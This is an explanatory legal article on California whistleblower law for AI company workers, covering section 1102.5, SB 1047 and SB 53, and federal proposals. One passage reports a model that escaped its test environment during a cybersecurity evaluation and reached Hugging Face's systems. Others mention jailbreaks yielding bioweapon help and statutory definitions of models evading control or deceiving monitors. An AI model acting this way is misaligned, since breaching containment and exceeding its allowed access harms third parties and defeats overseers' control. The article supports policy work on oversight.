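# California Labor Code section 1102.5 and whistleblower protection for AI company workers

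## How section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is the state's general whistleblower statute. It forbids employers to retaliate against, or punish, an employee for reporting a violation of law to the government or to the right person inside the company. The Legislature enacted it in 1984 and has widened it several times since. The statute is not specific to technology, and the leading cases involve a paint manufacturer, a nightclub and a city government.

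Private employment in California is "at will" by default, which means an employer can dismiss a worker at any time, for a poor reason or for none, unless a contract or statute forbids it. Whistleblower statutes such as section 1102.5 are exceptions to that rule, and a worker who wants to complain safely needs to be covered by one. California's law is the relevant one for many of the people who build the most advanced AI models, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that combined safety duties for developers of the largest models with protection for their whistleblowers. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, protects certain reports about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Section 1102.5 is older and broader than either, and remains the starting point for an AI worker who has seen the company break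 a law.

### What an employer may not do

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) has ten subdivisions. These six define the employer's obligations and who bears them:

- Subdivision (a) forbids an employer to make, adopt or enforce any rule, regulation or policy that prevents employees from making the reports the statute covers. (Whether a signed contract counts as a "policy" is a separate question.)
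- Subdivision (b) is the core. It forbids retaliation for a report, and also retaliation because the employer believes that the employee has made a report or may make one. A company that hunts for the person who called a regulator and dismisses the wrong engineer has still broken the law.
- Subdivision (c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would result in a violation. The wording is tighter here. It has no "reasonable cause to believe" clause, so an employee who refuses an order on a mistaken reading of the law seems to have less cover than one who reports it.
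- Subdivision (d) extends the protection to acts in a former job. An AI company cannot punish a new hire for having reported a previous employer.
- Subdivision (h) covers family members of a person who has reported, or whom the employer suspects of it.
- Subdivision (i) widens the word "employer" to take in some companies that use workers supplied by another firm.

Subdivision (g) excludes some matters from the section, including trade secret information, which is a large exception for an AI company. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints* lists discharge, demotion, suspension and cuts in pay or hours as examples of retaliation.

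### The four conditions of a protected disclosure

An employee's report is a protected disclosure, meaning that retaliation for it is unlawful, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The report must also go to a recipient listed in the statute: a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation, or a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

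Section 1102.5 does not cover disclosures to the press or the public, so an engineer who gives a newspaper evidence of a crime, or posts it online, gets no protection from the section, however serious the crime. Employees can report to the government through a whistleblower hotline, which section 1102.7 requires the Attorney General to run. The Attorney General must refer calls to the responsible agency and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

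Until the Legislature amended section 1102.5 in 2013, it did not protect employees of private companies who reported violations only to their employer. That history led to a dispute over the word "disclose", which the California Supreme Court settled in 2023 in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* A bartender at an Orange County nightclub had told the owner that he owed her wages for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The Court of Appeal held that she had disclosed nothing, because the owner already knew about the unpaid wages. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. Justice Liu wrote that a report is protected even if the recipient already knows of the violation, and even if the recipient is the wrongdoer. He reasoned that wrongdoers are often well placed to correct their own violations, and that the opposite rule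 would leave a second employee unprotected when they came forward to support the first.

This matters in an AI company, where a safety researcher will often be raising something that management has already discussed. The phrase at the end of subdivision (b) also matters there, because it protects a report whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. Without it, an employer could argue that security and compliance staff who reported a problem were only doing their work.

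A report can be protected even if the employee was wrong about the violation, but the belief must have been reasonable given the facts the employee had. Liu read the clause as an objective test that excludes mere disagreements over discretionary decisions, policy choices or "interpersonal dynamics". Reports of dangers that break no law are excluded for the same reason.

### Contractors and agency staff

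All of these protections apply only to employees, not independent contractors. AI companies rely on many contractors, including outside testers who probe models for dangerous behavior. A contractor whom the company has misclassified may still have a claim, whatever the contract calls them, because the Labor Code presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee unless the hiring business can show otherwise. That presumption is subject to a long list of exemptions.

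Staff supplied by an agency are better off than true contractors because they are already somebody's employees, but the AI company can argue that it never employed them. Subdivision (i) defeats much of that argument by counting as an employer any "client employer" under section 2810.3, broadly a business that takes workers from a labor contractor for work within its usual course of business. Section 2810.3 leaves out businesses that use five or fewer supplied workers at a time, and its definition of "worker" excludes salaried professionals who are exempt from overtime pay. An hourly data annotator placed by an agency therefore fits more easily than a well-paid engineer placed the same way, although the engineer could argue that subdivision (i) still applies because it says "includes, but is not limited to". The subdivision also covers certain employers on shared worksites. CalChamber's *Protection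 for Reporting Labor Code Violations*, a guide for employers, describes these as companies that created a hazard, exposed workers to it or had responsibility for correcting it. That could help a builder at a data center, but probably few others in the industry.

Justice Jenkins (2025), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Brown v. City of Inglewood*, held that elected officials are not employees under section 1102.5 and cannot sue under it. The plaintiff, Wanda Brown, was Inglewood's elected treasurer. She accused the mayor of approving an overpayment of about $77,000 to a city contractor, and alleged that the city then retaliated by, among other things, cutting her monthly salary from $8,000 to $1,404.

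The decision was not about contractors, but its reasoning is relevant to them. When a statute doesn't define "employee", courts have generally applied the common-law test, which depends mainly on how much control the hirer has over the work. Jenkins declined to apply that test mechanically. He looked to the statute's history and purpose and found a concern with rank-and-file workers who face retaliation from supervisors and managers. An agency worker whom an AI company supervises daily fits that description rather well, unlike a consultant with a dozen clients.

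### How an employee proves the claim

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so most cases depend on whether the company dismissed the employee because of the report or for some other reason. Section 1102.6, added in 2003 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, divides the burden of proof between employee and employer. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal or other action. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report.

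For years some courts ignored this and used a test borrowed from federal discrimination law, which required the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Wallen Lawson lost in the trial court under that test. He sold paint in Lowe's stores for PPG, a manufacturer. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG later fired him, citing missed sales targets and poor evaluations. Because some of these problems were real, he could not show that PPG's reasons were a pretext.

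In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote for the California Supreme Court that Lawson did not have to prove that PPG's stated reason for firing him was a pretext. An employer can have both a genuine reason and a retaliatory one, and the employee meets the first burden by showing that the retaliatory reason contributed to the decision. The same rule applies at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case before trial. PPG objected that too many weak claims would reach a jury. Kruger replied that employers can also raise their own defense at summary judgment, and that PPG should take any complaint that the employee's burden is too easy to meet to the Legislature.

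An employer can defeat a section 1102.5 claim by proving that it would have taken the same action even if the employee had not made the report. According to *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, a note by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, this proof also defeats a request for attorney's fees. Companies that keep careful performance records are best able to use this defense.

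A dismissal at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such a case. Ryan Beiermeister, the company's vice president of product policy, had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination* reports that the company told her it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, and that she called the allegation "absolutely false". TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* reports that the decision was not due to any issue she had raised.

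If she had made a protected disclosure about the product, she would not need to prove that the discrimination charge was a sham, only that her report was also a factor in her dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the charge alone. But opposing a product is not in itself a protected disclosure. Unless she had reasonable cause to believe that the plan violated a particular law, and reported the violation, her objection would be the kind of policy disagreement that Kolla's does not protect, and the question of OpenAI's motive would not arise.

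### Whether the 90-day presumption applies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), in force since January 1, 2024, created a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of protected activity. The bill put that presumption in section 98.6 of the Labor Code and in the equal pay law. It also amended section 1102.5 but did not add the presumption there. *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the pending bill, mistakenly describes section 1102.5 as already having the presumption, which appears in neither that section nor section 1102.6.

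An employee dismissed within 90 days of a report can bring claims under both section 1102.5 and section 98.6, and use the presumption in the section 98.6 claim. Section 98.6 forbids retaliation for conduct described in the chapter of the Labor Code that contains section 1102.5. Liu noted in Kolla's that section 98.6 incorporates violations of section 1102.5, and the law firm LCW likewise reads it as covering certain whistleblowing under that section.

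It is less clear how much the presumption helps. The bill's author said it would shift the burden of proof to the employer. The Senate Judiciary Committee described a weaker effect, in which the employer need only produce evidence of a legitimate reason and the employee must then show that the reason is a pretext. On that reading, the presumption gets an employee with no inside evidence past the first step. The clear and convincing standard of section 1102.6 helps the employee more after that step, but only in the claim under section 1102.5.

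### Remedies and the record of enforcement

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and the court may award attorney's fees if the suit succeeds. Section 98.6 adds reinstatement and lost wages. Section 1102.5 also imposes a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. SB 497 extended that penalty from corporations and limited liability companies to all employers, and directed the money to the employee instead of the state.

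The $10,000 penalty is trivial for a large AI company. SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large when its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the penalty is 0.002 percent of that amount. A lawsuit for damages may deter the company more, because a senior researcher's lost pay can include stock worth far more than the penalty and the lawsuit brings internal messages into evidence.

Instead of suing, a worker can file a complaint with the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces labor law. The California Labor Code's *Section 98.7* (2024) gives the worker one year to file, with extensions for good cause. The Commissioner can order reinstatement, back pay with interest, and penalties, and must sue an employer that neither appeals nor complies. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *2021 Retaliation Complaint Report* describes a 2021 appeal in which the court held that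 an arbitration agreement does not stop the Commissioner from investigating or suing, which gives this route an advantage for workers who have signed one.

CalMatters (2023) reported that the office decided 237 retaliation claims in 2021. It dismissed 228 for lack of evidence, and workers won the other nine. The backlog of claims awaiting investigation had reached 4,878 by April 2023.

These figures are only rough evidence about section 1102.5. They combine almost four dozen anti-retaliation statutes and leave out private lawsuits and settlements. Settlements of COVID-related complaints alone came to about $1 million in 2021. The 237 decisions of 2021 also predate both the Lawson decision and SB 497. Newer counts are hard to find. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Bureau of Field Enforcement Report*, a page listing the state's labor enforcement reports, still had 2021 as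 its latest year for retaliation complaints when the department revised it in June 2026.

### A claim that succeeds

In a hypothetical case, a security engineer at an AI company in San Francisco finds in the server logs that an intruder has copied the unencrypted names and medical details of thousands of California users. State law requires the company to notify the people affected, and since January 2026 the deadline has generally been 30 days after discovery. Two months pass without a notice. The engineer learns that a vice president has decided to keep the breach secret, and she writes to the head of security that the company is breaking the notification law. Five weeks later the company fires her, citing "poor collaboration".

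She is an employee, and the head of security has authority over her and can investigate. The notification law is a state statute. The logs and the missed deadline give her reasonable cause to believe the company has violated it, even if the intruder's copy later turns out to be unreadable. It does not matter that the head of security already knew, or that reporting breaches was her job.

Her evidence of causation is the timing and a note from the vice president asking whether she is "going to be a problem", which her lawyer finds in the company's internal messages. That should be enough to show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company now needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and her two good performance reviews from the previous year make that difficult. She also adds a claim under section 98.6, which presumes retaliation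 because the company dismissed her five weeks after her report, well within the 90-day limit. She can recover damages, probably her legal fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000.

The outcome depends heavily on where she sent the message. If she had given the logs to a reporter and told nobody else, section 1102.5 would not have protected her. If she had also reported internally, that report would still be protected, but the company could say that it dismissed her for the leak, which might well be the legitimate, independent reason it needs.

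## Why dangers that break no law fall outside the statute

The security engineer in that example has a claim only because a statute required her company to tell users about the breach. Many dangers that worry people inside AI companies are not covered by any such statute. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on June 4, 2024.

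Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, but of those only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the coalition formed after Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it.

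The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to outsiders. Ordinary whistleblower protections also "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned the signatories were not yet regulated. Those risks ranged from misinformation to losing control of autonomous AI systems, which they thought could cause human extinction.

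They asked advanced AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding equity that a worker has already earned;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
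- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should try it before going public. But the last commitment still goes well beyond section 1102.5, which does not protect disclosures to the public.

The letter asked companies for promises, not for a particular statute. A company can make a promise quickly, but it can also withdraw it or interpret it narrowly. OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to its safety record and to an anonymous hotline it had opened about two months earlier. It later published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation, but AIWI warns that this protection may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

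### A dangerous release under section 1102.5

In 2025, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, published *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The paper describes section 1102.5 as the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies, and its restriction to violations of law as the most important gap.

One example is a model that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting designed to get around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company learns this from its own tests and releases the model anyway. An employee who worked on the tests tells the government. Suppose the company then fires her, all before 2026.

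The employee reported to a government agency, which is one of the recipients listed in section 1102.5, and the test results make her belief in the danger reasonable. Her claim fails because no statute specifically forbade a company to release a model with bad test results. Stronger evidence would not help her, because it would show the danger and not a violation. Even if the company admitted that it fired her for the report, section 1102.5 would give her no remedy.

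Oddly, the "reasonable cause" clause might protect an employee who reasonably but wrongly thought a regulation banned the release, but it would not protect a colleague who had checked and found no such regulation.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a second version that is harder to classify. Tests show that the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its employees consider easy to circumvent, and publicly misrepresents the results. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might find a charge that fits, because the United States has some very broad criminal laws. But the employee has to decide whether to report before the disaster, when it is highly uncertain that the company has broken any law.

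Bullock and Arnold compare this with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. At first it was unclear whether Napster was legal, and by the time the courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology that raised the question again. The Supreme Court did not settle the question until 2005.

A recent incident at OpenAI raises the same difficulty. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how a model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government would have had any protection. Such a warning would have been more useful than a report after the intrusion, but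 harder to protect, because someone who reported it afterwards could at least try to rely on the laws against unauthorized access to computers.

### Ways around the gap

An employee can look for a broad law that the company may have broken. California's false advertising law forbids untrue or misleading statements made to sell a product, and securities law forbids companies from deceiving their investors, even if their shares do not trade publicly. In the cyberattack example, the false public statements about testing could violate one or both. The employee's disclosure would then be protected, provided that she reported the false statements and not just the danger.

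This works only if the company has made a false statement. In the bioweapon example, the company could keep quiet about the tests or publish a vague claim that would be hard to prove false, such as that it takes misuse seriously. An employee can improve her chances by having a lawyer draft the report, but she won't know whether a judge accepts the connection until after she has lost her job.

California courts also allow employees to sue for wrongful termination when their dismissal violates public policy. Lawyers call this a Tameny claim, after a 1980 California Supreme Court decision. It comes from case law, so it doesn't depend on the wording of section 1102.5.

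A public-policy claim still requires a policy "tethered to" a constitutional or statutory provision, as the California Supreme Court restated in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998). In that case, an aircraft parts inspector said his employer had fired him for complaining about shipments of defective parts. The court let his claim proceed by accepting administrative regulations as a source of public policy, according to FindLaw's *Employment Law Group Update*. That helped the inspector because aviation already had detailed safety regulations, whereas AI had almost none before 2026.

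The tester could argue that the laws against biological weapons express a fundamental policy, and that firing her for warning about such weapons violates it. A court might agree, but Advocate's *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* lists as an element of the claim that the policy was well established at the time of the dismissal. The company would reply that no established policy governed what it did with its test results. The Institute for Law & AI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict how such a claim will go, because so much depends on how a particular court views the facts. The claim is also mainly a remedy for dismissal, so it is poorly suited to a worker whose manager has only cut her pay or moved her to a worse job.

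Ben Gantt, a Harvard Law School student writing for the labor law blog OnLabor, thinks an employee fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might win on this ground. He adds that a possible win in court is not enough to encourage whistleblowing, because employees need assurance beforehand that they will keep their jobs.

Section 6310 of the Labor Code forbids retaliation against employees who complain to a government agency or their employer about employee safety or health (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities*, 2024). It would protect a technician who reports exposed wiring in a data center. The model in the bioweapon example endangers the public, and the company's employees face no more danger than anyone else. A complaint about the model would therefore be hard to present as a complaint about working conditions.

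Two federal statutes protect people who report securities violations. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, covers employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to private companies, but since a 2018 Supreme Court decision it has protected only workers who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before the retaliation.

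Anthropic's staff gained Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company went public on November 19, 2026. Staff at Google and Meta already had it. An Anthropic researcher who thinks the company is misleading shareholders about the safety of its models is now federally protected if she raises this with a manager, even if she hasn't gone to the SEC. She also has more company statements to check, because a listed company must publish regular reports on its business and risks.

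The change is smaller than it sounds because section 1102.5 already protected reports of securities fraud, including internal ones. Neither federal statute covers a danger that the company has honestly disclosed. If Anthropic tells investors that criminals could misuse its models and then releases a model they could misuse, it may have endangered the public without deceiving shareholders.

The history of section 806 is also a reason not to rely on it too heavily. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who helped write the section, complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those whistleblowers worked for private subsidiaries of listed companies. Congress closed that loophole in 2010, after their cases had been dismissed.

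### Whether fear of retaliation keeps people silent

An employee with a good lawyer might well gain protection through one of these routes. But the uncertainty matters if it stops people from reporting, and there is some evidence on this from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020 and covering 15 industries.

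Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including 20 to 30 percent who unjustly lost their jobs. The ranges allow for cases where the facts were unclear. Fear of retaliation was a discouraging factor in 43 to 83 percent of cases. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was about as common, at 40 to 83 percent, and a law against retaliation can do little about that doubt.

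All 30 of these people reported anyway, so the study cannot show how many others stayed silent. The sample also favors famous cases, which may have involved harsher retaliation than usual, and 43 percent of the organizations were government bodies. None of the cases involves frontier AI. A senior AI researcher may find a new job more easily than a nuclear engineer, but may also have far more equity to lose. The study is reasonable evidence that retaliation is common and that potential whistleblowers worry about it, but its percentages are not estimates for AI companies.

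### Laws that protect reports of danger

The tester would have had a better case in New York. Since 2022, section 740 of the New York Labor Law has protected an employee who reports an activity that she reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. She must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Before 2026, if one tester in Manhattan and another in San Francisco had both warned the same company and then sent the same report to the same agency, only the tester in Manhattan would have had clear protection.

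Illinois has a law similar to New York's, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states. The Illinois Whistleblower Act uses nearly the same danger standard and requires only a "good faith belief", which is probably easier to show than a reasonable belief. Neither state had to write a special law for AI. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Illinois act applies to employees in every industry.

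Both borrowed a standard that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act has applied to government employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The Act would protect a government scientist who tests AI models, but not a company employee who runs the same tests.

Some AI company employees may have federal protection under section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, which protects employees of federal contractors who report dangers to public health or safety. Several AI companies sell their models to the government. It is unclear whether the danger must arise from the federal contract itself, so an employee worried about a consumer product could not count on this statute.

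U.S. Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) would extend the danger standard to AI workers nationwide. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or a suitable person inside the company. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger that meets the standard. A worker who won a retaliation case would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees.

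The tester's report would probably qualify. The bill's weak point is its phrase about an appropriate response, which the older federal law does not contain. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to delete that phrase. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could cite almost any response as a defense. In the cyberattack example, the company would cite the safeguards it had added, and the employee would have to show that those safeguards were too weak. Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill leaves out violations of state law, although states have regulated AI faster than Congress has.

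The bill has support from both parties but has made little progress. According to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, the latest action as of June 2026 was the bill's referral to a Senate committee on May 15, 2025. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, reported in mid-October that the defense bill had passed the full House but only the committee stage in the Senate. No report that Congress had adopted the amendment had appeared by early December 2026, so the federal protection still seems to be only a proposal. In California, SB 53 has filled part of the gap since January, for some employees and for the largest dangers.

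### The case against wider protection

Companies have good reasons to resist a law that protects every disclosure about a danger. The Institute for Law & AI, which favors new legislation, describes two. A competitor could hire an employee who knows how a model works and obtain its secrets through disclosures presented as whistleblowing. And a public warning that explains how a model helps to make weapons could teach other people to use it that way.

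The institute answers that the law can limit who may receive a report. If it protects only disclosures to a designated government office or hotline that can handle sensitive information securely, an employee gets no protection for giving secrets to a rival or a newspaper. This is a good answer to the worry about leaks, if the office is secure. But the signatories of the Right to Warn letter also asked to be able to go public when other channels fail. Gitau and colleagues would allow going public in limited cases, including when the danger is imminent and serious.

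A secure channel will still receive weak or speculative reports, which someone has to read. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as the office rarely acts on them, but they also cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through the tips it receives. An AI office would need enough staff with the technical knowledge to tell a serious test result from a vague worry.

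The danger standard excludes some weaker reports because it requires a specific danger. Bullock and Arnold expect the federal bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, "for better or worse". The tester in the bioweapon example could meet the standard with her results. A colleague who believes, based mostly on an argument about how the company trains its models, that the next model will escape human control would find the standard much harder to meet.

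## What SB 1047 proposed and what SB 53 changed

Less than three months after the Right to Warn letter, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that would have protected the tester in the bioweapon example. It was mainly a safety bill, but it also had a whistleblower section. It would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the pending bill, opens by quoting the Right to Warn letter. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that lawmakers expanded the whistleblower section on that committee's recommendation.

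The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have let workers tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" even if the company had broken no law. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes; or other harms of similar gravity.

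The bill's definition of "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. An outside red-teamer, someone hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses, would have qualified. But the section's ban on retaliation named only reports to the two state officials, so an employee who told only her manager about a danger that broke no law would have had no clear protection. The penalty was still the $10,000 set by section 1102.5.

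Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings, and left out smaller models that might prove just as dangerous. None of these objections concerned the whistleblower protections, but the veto blocked them too.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, gives the example of a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky but legal. The group suggested that policymakers consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps with a "good faith" standard. According to the San Francisco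 Public Press, the group also favored covering contractors and third parties.

By March 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was a short measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) supported protecting reports of more than violations of law because regulators mostly lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without inside information. In July, Wiener drew on the expert report to add duties for the companies.

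The table compares SB 1047 with three versions of SB 53. The March version is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as amended that month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July version.

| | SB 1047, final | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk | The same | Employees and contractors; a ban on gagging outside evaluators | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
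| Size of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million for some harms | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | The same, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, from one incident |
| Cyberattack directed by a person | Yes, on critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who may receive the report | Attorney General, Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, colleague able to act | The same, plus a manager | The same, but the colleague must also be a covered employee |

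Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 helped employees, but most of the other late changes hurt them. The decisive amendments are dated September 5, 2025, days before the session ended. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions and noted that red-teamers and auditors had lost their protection. When the Public Press asked why the text had changed, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the organizations involved. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

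### Reports of danger under section 1107.1

SB 53 narrows the gap in section 1102.5 by protecting some employees who report certain dangers even when nobody has broken a law, and by creating new duties whose breach any employee can report.

The protection for reports of danger is in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. A frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. According to the text on FindLaw, the report must go to one of four recipients:

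- the Attorney General, including through the whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Much depends on the definitions in section 1107, also on FindLaw. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way the company develops, stores, uses or deploys a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

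- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in a substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

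A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to, alteration of or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), resulting in death, injury or property damage; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

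### New duties that any employee can report

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

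A company that breaches one of these duties violates a state statute, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the breach, and section 1107.1 expressly preserves that right. Employees can report to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the larger number of reportable safety issues the law's major success. A release that ignores the company's own safety policy, which was the expert group's example, is now a violation if the policy is part of a large developer's framework. But each company writes its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

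### Notice, internal channels and lawsuits

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work and sending an equivalent to remote staff, or by giving employees a written notice each year and having them acknowledge it. A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel where covered employees can report concerns anonymously. It must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, except those accused in a report.

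An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly and then have no claim if the company identified and fired her.

In a lawsuit, the burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.6. The employee can also ask for an early injunction, such as an order keeping her in her job while the case continues. The court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

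Lawyers and critics disagree about what money employees can recover. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees may sue for damages. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law doesn't spell out damages or back pay. She is right about the wording. The law mentions attorney's fees and injunctions, and adds that remedies under other laws remain available. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million is for failures to publish, report or follow the framework, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The Institute for Law & AI puts the penalty for retaliation at the $10,000 that applied before SB 53.

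### Three people with the same test results

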